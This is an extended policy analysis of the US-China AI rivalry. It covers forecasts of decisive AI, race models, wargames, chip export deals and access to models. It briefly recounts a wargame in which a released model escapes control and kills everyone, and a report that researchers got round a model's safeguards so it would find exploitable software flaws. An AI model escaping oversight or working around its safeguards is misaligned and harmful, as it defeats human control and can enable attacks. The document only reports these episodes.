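American officials talk much more about winning the AI race than about when it will end. Introducing the AI Action Plan in July 2025, President Trump wrote that the United States must have "unquestioned and unchallenged" technological dominance, but the plan did not mention AGI. Dean Ball, who worked on the plan in the White House, told TIME that most people in the administration thought it unlikely that AI would rapidly improve itself. In their view, AI could be worth competing over for many years without giving anyone a decisive advantage on a particular date.

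Other officials have taken an early date more seriously. In 2022 Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, began planning with several departments for the possible arrival of AGI. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire it. Rendall and colleagues report that by September 2026 Trump was proclaiming "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" That sounds as if he believes the race has a finish line, but it could equally be a slogan, and he gave no date.

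Some of the people who tell officials about the AI race benefit from it. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* argues that the idea of a race may rest on misconceptions about China's priorities, and that some of its promoters want contracts, looser rules or investment. After DeepSeek's release, OpenAI's chief lobbyist told the White House that the American lead was narrowing and that it should cut regulation. The US Air Force had a similar interest in high estimates of Soviet missile numbers. These motives are a reason to look for forecasts from people who gain nothing from an early date, though they don't make the warnings false.

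According to the Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, the belief that the first country to reach AGI wins is part of what led to American controls on chip exports.

### What officials in Beijing seem to expect

Most reports on Chinese official thinking describe a slower competition. According to Mazarr, Chinese experts do not see a moment of profound strategic disadvantage approaching, and they consider spreading and applying AI as important as having the strongest model. Delaney writes that influential people in China seem more likely than those in the United States to doubt that today's language models will lead to superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues conclude that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence.

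These are outsiders' readings of a government that says little publicly about its internal debates. Delaney's comparison also implies that some influential people in China disagree with the sceptics. A government racing in secret would be glad if foreigners thought it was not.

If the reports are right, Chinese leaders have little reason to attack American AI projects or to concede much in exchange for limits on them. Mueller suggests that China might even be content to let the United States reach AGI first, copy what it could and then put the technology to better use. Americans who expect a decisive lead soon would also rather wait than settle, so neither side will probably hurry to make a deal.

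The danger would come if Chinese leaders suddenly expected decisive AI much sooner. A state whose expected wait fell from 20 years to four would cross the threshold in the illustration, even if the technology had barely changed. Mazarr thinks something like this could happen if a single, obvious breakthrough forced one side to consider strategic defeat.

### Whether delay or speed is more dangerous

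Sarah Kreps, a political scientist, thinks the wait for AGI is more dangerous than its arrival. States often cannot tell what a rival can do or whether it plans to attack, so they assume the worst, arm themselves and frighten the rival into doing the same. AI makes rivals even harder to judge because much of the progress is in data and code that outsiders can't see. Kreps therefore argues that a fast and fairly open race could be safer than a slow and secret one. She also hopes AGI would help governments simulate crises and notice when they were misreading each other.

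She assumes that governments could follow each other's progress through published tests, computing power and similar signs, though she admits that a state that showed its progress might lose out to one that hid it. Her main historical example raises another difficulty. She describes the years from 1945 to 1962 as a time of deep uncertainty, with crises in Berlin, Korea and Cuba. But the Korean War, the Cuban crisis and the later Berlin crisis all came after the first Soviet atomic test. That test settled when the Soviet Union would have the bomb, but new uncertainties followed, such as how many missiles Khrushchev had. The arrival of AGI might also settle the question of timing and create new uncertainties.

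Brundage sees the speed itself as the danger. In 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all stated in their safety policies that they might relax their safeguards if competitors did. He also notes that outside testers then had days or weeks to examine a new model, whereas two years earlier companies had sometimes held models back for many months. He thinks competition explains part of the change, though better testing methods could also have contributed. Governments had years during the Cold War to develop ideas such as mutual assured destruction, but AI could change the strategic situation within months. A state that thought its rival was about to neutralise its nuclear weapons might then strike on incomplete information.

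In the bargaining model, a faster race shortens the period of uncertainty but raises the chance that power will shift next year. Kreps's proposal therefore helps only if openness reassures a rival more than the earlier date alarms it. That seems possible if the two countries are equally advanced, but if one is clearly ahead, openness would show the other exactly how little time it had.

### How much power would shift

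Fearon doubts that AGI would overturn nuclear deterrence, however soon it came. To do so, AGI would have to give its owner either a first strike that destroyed a rival's nuclear forces or a nearly perfect defence against them. A first strike would depend on thousands of steps that nobody could test together beforehand, and the attacker might lose a city if one failed. The defender could also hide weapons, use decoys and keep its control systems off outside networks. A nearly perfect defence would have to stop every means of delivery, not just missiles.

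His example is North Korea, which has about 2 percent of China's population and a tiny economy but is quite safe from invasion because it has nuclear weapons. By the same reasoning, even enormous economic growth from AGI would not allow the United States or China to conquer the other.

If Fearon is right, a wrong date would do much less harm. In the illustration, a small enough shift never leads to an attack, whatever the date. But his argument is strongest when national survival is at stake. He accepts that AI could help a country seize territory its opponent considers less than vital, and that better targeting could help China disable American forces early in an attack on Taiwan. The date could still matter a great deal in those cases. He also expects AGI to make it easier for small groups to acquire weapons of mass destruction, a danger that bargaining between two governments would not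 remove.

Mueller argues that what leaders believe about AGI matters more for stability than when it actually arrives. A leader who wrongly thinks a rival is about to escape nuclear retaliation may still attack. This is true of the decision to attack, since nobody can act on a date they do not know. But the true date determines what happens afterwards. If both governments expect AGI in 2045 and it arrives in 2030, their shared belief will keep the peace for a while, but they will have no agreement when they need one.

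Fearon and Mueller are compatible, because one writes mostly about what AGI could do and the other about what leaders might fear. Together they suggest that reassuring leaders about power may be more useful than improving their forecasts. Nobody can establish in advance when decisive AI will arrive, but a government can make its nuclear forces harder to destroy now, and if it trusts those forces to survive, it has less reason to fear AI's arrival at any date.

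### Game models of the race

In the RAND report *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) calculated when two countries would race. Each can develop AI carefully or accelerate. The first to reach AGI gets W and the other gets L. If only one accelerates, the careful country's chance of being first falls from a half to x. If either accelerates, both lose r, which represents dangers such as losing control of the AI. Accelerating alone raises a country's expected prize by (0.5 − x)(W − L). If this is more than r, both accelerate, although both would be better off if neither did.

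In a second version, AGI has a fixed chance of arriving in each round, which is λ if a round lasts a year. While they wait, careful countries earn C a year each, and a country that accelerates alone earns F. If both choose a course at the start and keep to it, restraint is stable when

[(0.5 − x)(W − L) − r] × λ/(1 − λ) < C − F

Let W = 100, L = 40 and x = 0.3, so that accelerating is worth an extra 12. Suppose r is 6 and careful development earns 1 more a year than accelerating. Restraint is then stable if both governments expect to wait more than seven years for decisive AI. Neither gains by racing if they expect ten years, but both race if they expect five. Wrongly expecting five years instead of ten would therefore start a race that a correct forecast would have prevented.

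Abraham and colleagues conclude that a distant date favours restraint, but this holds only while the prize outweighs the danger. If r is raised to 18 and accelerating now earns 1 more a year until AGI arrives, restraint is stable only if both sides expect AGI *within* seven years, because the prospect of imminent disaster then outweighs the yearly gain. Expecting AGI sooner than it will arrive could therefore start a race or prevent one, depending on whether leaders want AGI more than they fear it.

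The two countries in this model share the same beliefs and cannot attack each other, so the model can't show what happens when they expect different dates. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, another RAND paper, allows sabotage. In the simplest version, both economies grow fastest if the countries cooperate, but each prefers to sabotage the other. Decisive weapons, repeated play and the option of striking first all make the rivalry worse. Cooperation becomes possible once Root adds growing shared dangers. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, argue that restraint is already the rational choice for each country.

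Repeated play can support restraint in Abraham and colleagues' model, but it increases rivalry in Root's. The models show which assumptions lead to a race, but they are not evidence of which assumptions Chinese or American leaders hold.

### Role-playing the race

Researchers have also used role-playing games to simulate the rivalry. TIME reported on a Paris session of one such game, Intelligence Rising, with 12 former officials, academics and AI researchers. In the game's version of 2026, the American team blocked all chip exports to China, and the moderator announced that a Chinese invasion of Taiwan had become more likely. By 2027, human-level AI was within reach, but nobody had spent anything that turn on making it safe. One team released a model it was unsure about, and the model escaped control and killed everyone.

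The designers built the game on the assumptions that very powerful AI would arrive within a few years and would probably be dangerous, so the ending is little evidence of whether either is true. The moderator told TIME that he wanted players to feel how quickly things could go wrong. According to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025), the developers reported similar behaviour in other sessions, where governments that thought they were falling behind sometimes used force to stop the leader.

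*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes a set of RAND exercises in which participants recommended how the US government should respond to the development of an AGI. Their advice depended on how much time they thought they had, which depended on how they defined AGI. Those who expected a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have required bypassing the government's usual procedures. This is fairly good evidence that beliefs about timing affect advice, at least among people who know they are in an exercise.

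RAND has since designed a game, Breakwater, to study preventive attacks. *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026) lists the game's main questions, including when a competitor would use cyberattacks or military force to slow a rival, and how beliefs about the timeline affect the risks that players accept. RAND describes the results of the early games as initial observations and hypotheses, so it is too early to treat Breakwater as evidence for or against such attacks.

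Role-play can reveal misunderstandings that a model would leave out. Swaine (2026), in *How China and America Can Move from Competition to Stability*, describes a crisis simulation in which the American team thought it was signalling restraint but the Chinese team saw preparations for combat. But role-play cannot show how often real governments would attack. League and Dawson (2026), in the War on the Rocks article *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, explain that researchers usually run a wargame only a few times and can't control for the players' backgrounds. Games also encourage players to act, while real leaders often prefer to wait. In Bas and Coe's historical cases, governments rarely attacked even when a rival's nuclear programme seemed close to success.

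### Threatening to sabotage a rival's AI

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued that any country seeking AI dominance should expect its rivals, fearing a decisive advantage, to disable the project. They called this mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with mutual assured destruction, and thought the threat would discourage countries from trying.

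Delaney breaks the argument into three claims and estimates a 70 percent chance that the first is true, that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone developed superintelligence. If China did expect this, Delaney sees a 60 percent chance that it would take action that delayed American AI by at least six months. If it did, Delaney sees a 60 percent chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. Together, these estimates imply about a 25 percent chance that the threat works as described. If scepticism in Beijing lowered the first estimate to 30 percent, the total would fall to about 11 percent.

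Timing is a problem for this kind of deterrence. If AI improves suddenly, China might notice too late to act. If it improves very slowly, the United States may never gain a decisive lead, and there would be nothing to deter. Delaney thinks that improvement over months or years would give China time to respond, but China would still have to guess when to act. Mazarr argues that there would be no obvious threshold for attacking and that intelligence would be too unreliable to justify starting a war. A government that judged too early that the threshold had been reached could then go straight to an attack, whereas under nuclear deterrence a government retaliates only after a strike.

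Mazarr instead proposes that both countries promise not to attack each other's AI projects, watch each other closely, and prepare their societies for accidents and misuse. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) similarly argue in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* that the United States should make its AI industry more resilient whatever course the technology takes. Neither proposal requires knowing when decisive AI will arrive, although Mazarr's depends on promises that each side would have reason to doubt.

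### How AI differs from the atomic bomb

Groves and a few officials controlled the American forecasts of the atomic bomb, and the public heard nothing until Hiroshima. Private companies lead AI development, and their executives announce expected dates to investors, customers and governments. Foreign analysts therefore have far more forecasts than Stalin's spies did, but many come from people with a commercial interest. As Kreps notes, a company's timetable may also differ from its government's, so a government can misjudge its own country's progress as well as a rival's.

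AI is easier to copy than the atomic bomb was. Even with the help of spies, the Soviet Union had to mine uranium and build reactors, whereas someone who steals a finished AI model needs only the computers to run it. Brundage cites experts at RAND who found that leading AI companies were years away from reliably keeping out the most capable state hackers. If they are right, a government that expects its lead to last for years is probably making a late error about its rival, much as Groves did.

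The atomic bomb also had a single first test, which showed the few people who knew about the project that the weapon worked. AI companies release many models, so forecasters can correct their mistakes about capability much more often. But forecasters learn little from a new model about how much an army could gain from it, and frequent releases may encourage governments to treat each one as the decisive step.

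Finally, analysts can roughly estimate how much compute a country has, because large data centres need a great deal of electricity and specialised chips from a handful of suppliers. But they cannot easily see who is using that compute, for what purpose or with which algorithms. Analysts who judge China's progress by counting its chips could repeat the CIA's mistake with Soviet uranium, especially if a chip shortage leads Chinese researchers to find methods that need fewer chips.

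## Deals on chips and access to models

The number of chips China has is an uncertain guide to its AI progress, but the United States has some control over that number. American companies design the best AI chips, and Washington decides which of them China may buy. Washington can also restrict who uses American AI models. It has to make both decisions without knowing when decisive AI will arrive, and the same sale could be harmless or very damaging depending on when it does.

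### Why the date matters for a chip sale

If decisive AI is two or three years away, a chip sold now will help the buyer when it matters most, and a buyer who is refused has no time to develop a replacement. If decisive AI is more than a decade away, the chip will be obsolete by then, and a buyer who is refused has a reason to build its own industry and enough time to do it. The International Center for Law & Economics' *US Export Controls on AI and Semiconductors* treats how soon decisive AI will arrive as the fundamental question about the American controls, which began in October 2022.

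An example with invented numbers shows where the balance might change. Suppose China makes chips with 20 units of computing power in the first year, and the United States could sell it another 100 units every year. Each chip is useful for four years. Chinese production grows by 50 percent a year if American chips are unavailable, but by 25 percent if they are available, because they take customers from Chinese chipmakers.

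| Decisive AI arrives at the end of | China's usable chips if the US sells | China's usable chips if the US withholds |
|---|---|---|
| Year 2 | 245 | 50 |
| Year 4 | 515 | 163 |
| Year 6 | 580 | 366 |
| Year 8 | 682 | 823 |
| Year 10 | 840 | 1,851 |

Withholding American chips leaves China with fewer chips if decisive AI arrives within seven years, but with more if it takes eight or longer. China reaches 500 units in year 4 with American chips and in year 7 without them, but it reaches 800 units two years sooner if the United States withholds them.

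The result depends mainly on how much withholding speeds up Chinese chipmakers. If their production grew by 35 percent a year without American chips, rather than 50 percent, withholding would still leave China with fewer chips in year 10. If withholding did not speed them up at all, China would have fewer chips at every date. The useful life of the chips matters less. If it were halved to two years, the point at which withholding starts to leave China with more chips would come only one year earlier.

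*2028* (2026), a policy paper by Anthropic, the American AI company that makes the Claude models, argues that controls have not sped up Chinese chipmaking much, because Beijing launched its largest chip programmes years before the controls began. It cites an analysis that the Chinese company Huawei would produce only 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia, the leading American AI chip company, in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. The International Center for Law & Economics points out, however, that Huawei has made smartphones with fairly advanced Chinese processors despite the restrictions. Both points can be true, because Chinese chipmakers can improve quickly and still fall further behind Nvidia.

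A single sale, the simpler case, adds 100 units for four years and is probably too small to hold back a whole industry. The seller's main risk is that decisive AI arrives while the chips are still in use. But the buyer needs months to install them and months more to train a model, so a sale today mostly affects new models a year or two from now.

Controls on chipmaking machines take longer to have an effect than controls on finished chips. The forum post *Chip production policy won't matter as much as you'd think* argues that chip production policies make little difference whether advanced AI arrives soon or much later, but its author later accepted that export controls on finished chips would probably matter.

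The example leaves out the seller's revenue and the growth of its own stock of chips. It also assumes that the seller never changes its policy. A government that withholds chips can start selling them if decisive AI turns out to be further away than it thought, but it can't take back chips it has sold. That is a reason to withhold chips when the date is very uncertain, though a foreign chip industry is also hard to undo once it exists.

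### The dates that advocates and critics assume

The best-known advocates of strict export controls expect powerful AI soon. In January 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that AI smarter than almost all people at almost everything would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027 and would require millions of chips. He thought smugglers might get tens of thousands into China, but probably not millions. If the controls held, he argued, only the United States and its allies would have such AI, and they might keep their lead because it would help them build better AI.

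A year later Amodei thought powerful AI could arrive within one to two years, according to Fortune (2026). In May 2026 Anthropic said it expected "transformative" AI to have arrived by 2028. The date seems to have slipped by about a year in 16 months, although the three statements are worded differently and the original range has not yet passed. Anthropic wants Washington to close loopholes in the controls to secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. It competes with the Chinese companies that would lose chips, so it gains if officials accept an early date.

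Critics of strict chip controls tend to assume that superintelligence will arrive later. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right* (February 2026) argued that tough controls made sense only if superintelligence was close, and that there was no clear path to it because making models larger seemed to have stopped producing breakthroughs. On this view, controls would shut American suppliers out of the world's largest chip market for little benefit.

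The claim about breakthroughs has held up poorly. In April Anthropic gave selected partners a model called Mythos Preview, and the developers of the Firefox browser used it to fix more security bugs in a month than in all of 2025. But the Brookings argument would still hold if models kept improving for many years without becoming decisive.

Other arguments depend less on when advanced AI will arrive. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that controls on chips and hardware alone will not stop China from developing it. Jake Sullivan, Biden's former adviser, and Tal Feldman have suggested planning for several possible futures. According to UDLAP Observatorio Global's *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), these futures depend on whether AI accelerates towards superintelligence, whether breakthroughs are easy to copy and whether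 China is racing for the frontier. Brookings reports that Sullivan and Feldman favour the tightest enforceable controls if AI is accelerating, copying is hard and China is racing.

### What the United States offered and what China accepted

Nvidia designed the H20, a weakened chip, to comply with earlier American limits. In April 2025 the Trump administration began requiring licences for it, which halted sales. In July the administration said it would grant the licences, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15 percent of the revenue. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said he wanted Chinese developers to depend on American technology. Chinese regulators discouraged companies from buying the chip.

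In December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H200, a much stronger chip. Under the official rule, issued in January as the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), officials would consider each application separately instead of normally refusing it. China could receive at most half as many of each product as American customers, and an American laboratory had to test samples of every shipment. The American government also collected a 25 percent tariff as the chips passed through the United States.

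Officials gave mostly commercial reasons. Trump said that the policy would support American jobs, manufacturing and taxpayers, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*. The Bureau of Industry and Security quoted Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees export controls, as saying that sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened* describes reports that officials also hoped to slow China's efforts to make its own chips while keeping Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips out of its reach. That motive makes most sense if the competition will last for many years. None of these statements included a date for decisive AI, so it is only an inference that the policy reflected a belief that such AI was far off.

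Saif Khan, who worked on technology policy in the Biden White House, estimated that the rule would allow about two million chips, with as much computing power as a typical American AI company had at the time. Liberal.gr's *ΗΠΑ*, which includes the estimate, also reports that Chinese companies had ordered more than two million H200s at about $27,000 each.

Far fewer chips reached Chinese buyers. China approved some imports in March 2026, according to PC Gamer's *China reportedly approves imports of Nvidia's H200 GPU* (2026), but withheld permission for large shipments. By November, about 600,000 chips were waiting in Hong Kong, while several large Chinese internet companies had received about 10,000 each, according to Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*. Washington had approved ten buyers. Even if each had received 10,000, the total would be a twentieth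 of Khan's estimate.

Nvidia announced on 17 November that it had stopped shipping these chips to China, without explaining why. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, said China had already largely refused them, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). The sale therefore helped Chinese AI much less than its critics had feared, mainly because of Beijing's decision. It probably did little to slow Chinese chipmakers either, since Beijing was protecting them from competition.

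Beijing's refusal fits reports that Chinese leaders expect a long competition, but a government that expected decisive AI soon might also avoid chips from a supplier that could cut it off. Chinese companies ordered far more chips than Beijing let in, so they evidently valued them more than their government did.

### Ten years ahead, or several months

On 30 November 2026, Trump said that Nvidia's Blackwell chips put the United States ten years ahead, but did not say how he had measured the lead, according to unwire.hk's *特朗普稱 NVIDIA 快推兩款新晶片 將令 Blackwell 過時* (2026). Amodei also thinks that the United States is "many years ahead" in making chips, but in a January interview reported in Semafor's *Anthropic* (2026), he compared selling such chips to China to "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea".

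A long lead in chips doesn't guarantee a long lead in AI. Anthropic estimates that the best American models are at least several months ahead of the best Chinese ones. A negotiator who assumed that a ten-year lead in chips meant a ten-year lead in AI would expect China to reach a given AI capability much later than it actually would.

Trump told Fox News in November 2026 that he would allow sales of Blackwells to China in "two years or three years", once Nvidia had something better. The Straits Times' *Trump suggests US can sell Blackwell chips to China in future* reports that he called the H200s "semi-obsolete". He judges a chip by whether it is still among the best on the market, but a buyer with enough older chips can still train a powerful model. If Anthropic's forecast is right, his schedule would release the Blackwells in late 2028 or 2029, just as AI was becoming decisive.

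### How a wrong date changes the terms

A chip is worth more when decisive AI is expected sooner. Suppose a chip lasts four years and decisive AI, if it has not yet arrived, has the same chance of arriving each year. If the expected wait is five years, there is a 59 percent chance that it will arrive while the chip is in use. If the expected wait is 35 years, the chance is 11 percent. The strategic part of the chip's value is therefore about five times as high in the first case.

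China's strategic gain from the chip is roughly equal to the United States' loss, so if both governments expect decisive AI at the same date, ordinary profit is their only reason to trade. A sale is easiest when the buyer expects decisive AI soon and the seller does not, because the buyer will then pay more than the seller thinks is needed to offset the risk. The table gives the likely effects of each error, all else equal.

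| Error | Price | Delay | Retaliation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seller expects decisive AI too early | Refuses good offers or asks too much | Slows the buyer in years that matter less, and may speed up its chip industry | Provokes it for little gain |
| Seller expects it too late | Settles for an ordinary commercial price | Gives up a delay it will later want | Avoids it for now |
| Buyer expects it too early | Overpays and accepts strict conditions | May neglect its own chipmakers to get foreign chips quickly | Reacts strongly to a refusal |
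| Buyer expects it too late | Offers little or turns chips away | Slows its own progress | Reacts mildly and later regrets it |

The decision to leave the 600,000 chips in Hong Kong may look like patient industrial policy if decisive AI takes until 2045, but like a mistake if it arrives by 2028, because the buyer will have expected it too late.

### Rented chips and retaliation

For several years Chinese companies could rent access to chips they weren't allowed to buy. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how data centres in Malaysia, Singapore and neighbouring countries imported American chips and provided computing power to China. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department issued a rule requiring a licence to supply advanced chips to any foreign data centre that will give Chinese companies more than a set amount of computing power. The limit is equivalent to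 about 750 H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

Politics influenced the timing at least as much as any new forecast did. Jensen Huang, who had lobbied hard for sales to China, had lost his job as head of Nvidia days earlier over a personal scandal. The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* links the original H200 decision to his close relationship with Trump. But officials had been working on a rule for some time, so his departure doesn't fully explain the timing.

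China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. One strong option was to resume China's ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, since the suspension of that ban was about to expire. Trump and Xi Jinping, China's leader, met in Shenzhen on 19 November and were visibly friendly. An economist quoted in NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump* thought Beijing should negotiate and hold off on new rare earth limits, which would wreck the trade truce. Analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) said the new American chip limits, an unfinished tariff deal and shifting politics in Washington could still strain relations.

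China faces a timing problem with minerals much like the American one with chips. A ban on mineral exports would hurt the United States at first, but it would also give it a reason to build its own supply. If Chinese leaders believed that decisive AI was two years away, they might think it worth using the ban now to get chips. If they expected a long competition, they would do better to save the threat for later.

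### Suspending access to a model

A company can, within hours, cut off access to a model that runs on its own computers, which makes access easier to withdraw than a chip. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to block all foreign nationals from its newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The company disabled both models worldwide and called the order disproportionate, according to *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic’s top models* (Stanciuc, 2026).

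The government was concerned about cybersecurity. According to AP's *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026), researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards that let the model find software flaws and potentially exploit them. Anthropic answered that the flaws were relatively simple and that other models could find them too. CBS News' *Anthropic says Trump administration lifted restrictions* also quotes Anthropic's warning that applying the same standard to every company would halt almost all new releases.

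Lutnick lifted the order on 30 June. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on standards and report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to reconsider, according to Deccan Herald's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's most powerful AI models*. Fable 5 became available to the public again on 1 July, but only US organisations approved by the government could use Mythos 5.

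This was a dispute between the American government and an American company, and no official said that decisive AI was near. But it shows that a government can reverse a restriction on access in less than three weeks. A government can restore access if it set the limit too early, or at least stop further use if it set the limit too late, whereas it cannot undo a sale of chips.

Investors warned that the suspension gave Chinese competitors time to catch up, according to IBTimes UK's *Howard Lutnick Reverses Export Freeze*, though there is no sign that the competitors gained much in so short a time. Foreign customers also now know that Washington can switch off a model, which may do more lasting harm. Even if the government never does it again, they have reason to pay less for American access or to keep an alternative ready.

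### Copying a model through its answers

Users keep what they have already learned from a model after they lose access to it. In distillation, developers send many questions to a strong model and train a weaker one on its answers, without needing the strong model's code or internal settings. Companies often do this with their own models, but American developers forbid competitors from doing it with theirs.

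In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot AI of using more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with Claude (Computer Weekly, *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*). In an advisory on 8 September, three US agencies, including the National Security Agency and the FBI, accused Chinese companies of "aggressive, industrial-scale distillation" (Financial Express, *What is AI distillation*). At the end of September OpenAI made a similar accusation against Moonshot (Ruberry 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*).

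China's commerce ministry called the claims groundless, said distillation was normal across the industry and threatened countermeasures if Washington punished Chinese companies. Chen and Li (2026), in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, report that it also accused the United States of a double standard. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) mentions a claim that an American company, Thinking Machines, used a Moonshot model to generate early training data.

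The accusers compete with the accused or represent a rival government, but other evidence suggests that distillation is widespread. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents and found that distillation from American models had spread from universities into industry. The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, which carries the review, notes that distillation can't reproduce all of a leading model's abilities or remove the need for advanced chips. The review doesn't establish how much of China's progress comes from distillation, or how much of the distillation was illegal.

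That uncertainty matters for bargaining because a government that withholds models to keep an 18-month lead will get only six months if its rival copies them that quickly. Chip controls may even encourage copying, because a company that is short of chips has more to gain from using the answers of another company's model. Copying is also hard to detect. Developers can block suspicious accounts, but Tom's Hardware reports that some foreign buyers obtain records of conversations that other people held through legitimate accounts.

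In July, American officials raised Chinese firms' alleged copying of AI technology with Chinese regulators in Chengdu. The Chinese side said it was open to acting against theft of intellectual property but made no concrete commitments. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, then threatened sanctions. The September accusation came shortly before a planned meeting between the two countries' leaders (Reuters, *US accuses Chinese AI firms of ‘malicious’ copying of AI technology*, 2026), so it may have been partly a negotiating move.

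### Chinese models that anyone can download

Many Chinese companies publish their models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model responds. Anyone with enough computing power can then run the model, and the company can't withdraw it, even if the decision to release it relied on expecting a weapon too early or too late. Users can also remove the safeguards, which worries Anthropic because some of these models could help people carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons.

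Downloadable models weaken the American position in any deal on access, because access is worth less as the gap between the best American models and the best free downloadable one shrinks. If the free models are six months behind, a promise of access gives at most a six-month head start on each new ability. That head start could be very valuable if AI is about to become decisive, but worth little otherwise.

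China also gives something up when its companies release models for free. If decisive AI is far off, these models can win foreign users and get them used to Chinese technology, but if it is close, a company that publishes its best work may be giving useful methods to its rivals. Anthropic reports that Chinese developers have begun to keep their best models private. That could mean they expect decisive AI sooner than they did, but Anthropic also mentions investors' doubts about how these companies will make money, which would explain the change even if their expectations are the same.

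## Deals on testing, pauses and limits on compute

A deal on testing, pauses or compute requires the United States and China both to hold back, and each has to trust that the other is doing so. In a chip sale, by contrast, each side gets something it wants. The two governments began to discuss mutual restraint in 2026. By the end of November they had announced several forms of contact but nothing that would slow either country's AI.

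### What the two governments agreed in 2026

The US and China began talks on AI guardrails when Trump visited Beijing in May. Bessent said the two countries would draw up best practices to keep the most powerful models away from criminals and terrorists. According to AsiaOne's *US, China are discussing AI guardrails to safeguard most powerful models*, Anthropic's Mythos had just exposed serious software flaws, and officials feared attacks on the financial system.

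When Xi visited Washington in September, the leaders formally set up a dialogue on AI and agreed to create a channel for warning each other of serious incidents. The dialogue is officially called the US-China Super Intelligence Dialogue. Trump wants to replace the word "artificial" because he thinks it makes the intelligence sound fake, according to the Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), so the name is no sign that either government expects superintelligence soon. The White House gave no start date for the channel and did not say which incidents would count, as the Greek technology site InfoCom noted.

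On 10 November Bessent said he expected the US and China to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen nine days later, and Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed no major military operation should begin without human involvement (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reported that Xi said more broadly that AI should always remain under human control. The two countries had already reached an agreement on AI in nuclear command and control in November 2024, and *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) proposed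 building on it.

Trump changed his position on global AI rules within about a day. On 19 November, Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported that he still opposed them. On 20 November he announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails", but WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of what they would be or when they would apply.

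| Subject | Announced by late November 2026 | Not announced |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents | A direct channel for serious ones | A start date, which incidents count, what each side must share |
| Testing | A plan to exchange practices | A common test, or a duty to hold back a model that fails one |
| Military use | Human involvement in major decisions | A way to check it |
| Guardrails | An intention to agree on some | Their content or timing |
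| Training and compute | Nothing | A pause, a ceiling or inspections |

The promise about military decisions is hard to verify, but each side gives up little by making it, because commanders have their own reasons to want control of their weapons. Each side also gives up little by exchanging testing practices. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* recommends what the researcher Matt Sheehan calls "parallel" action, in which each country adopts tests for its own benefit and neither makes them conditional on the other's. A government that tests for its own safety has little reason to stop when its forecast of decisive AI changes. But parallel action can't produce a pause that each side would accept only if the other did.

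### Did the talks depend on the American lead?

Bessent told CNBC in Beijing on 14 May that AI talks with China were possible "because we are in the lead". He did not think the same discussions would be happening if China were as far ahead (Avcioglu, 2026, *US can hold AI talks with China*).

Bessent's claim is a plausible account of China's motives, because a country that is behind gains more from a limit that stops its rival from pulling away. But the Soviet Union was also behind when it refused the Baruch Plan in 1946 and the American proposal to ban multiple warheads in 1970. The claim is also hard to test, because the United States has led in AI for as long as the two governments have discussed it.

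A lead also gives the country that holds it a reason to refuse limits. In September Trump said that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" and that China, because it was losing, wanted to stop American progress. He put the American lead at a year or a year and a half, and said some people put it at two, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. So the lead that Bessent credited with bringing China into the talks probably also helps explain why they produced so little.

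### How a wrong date affects each kind of restraint

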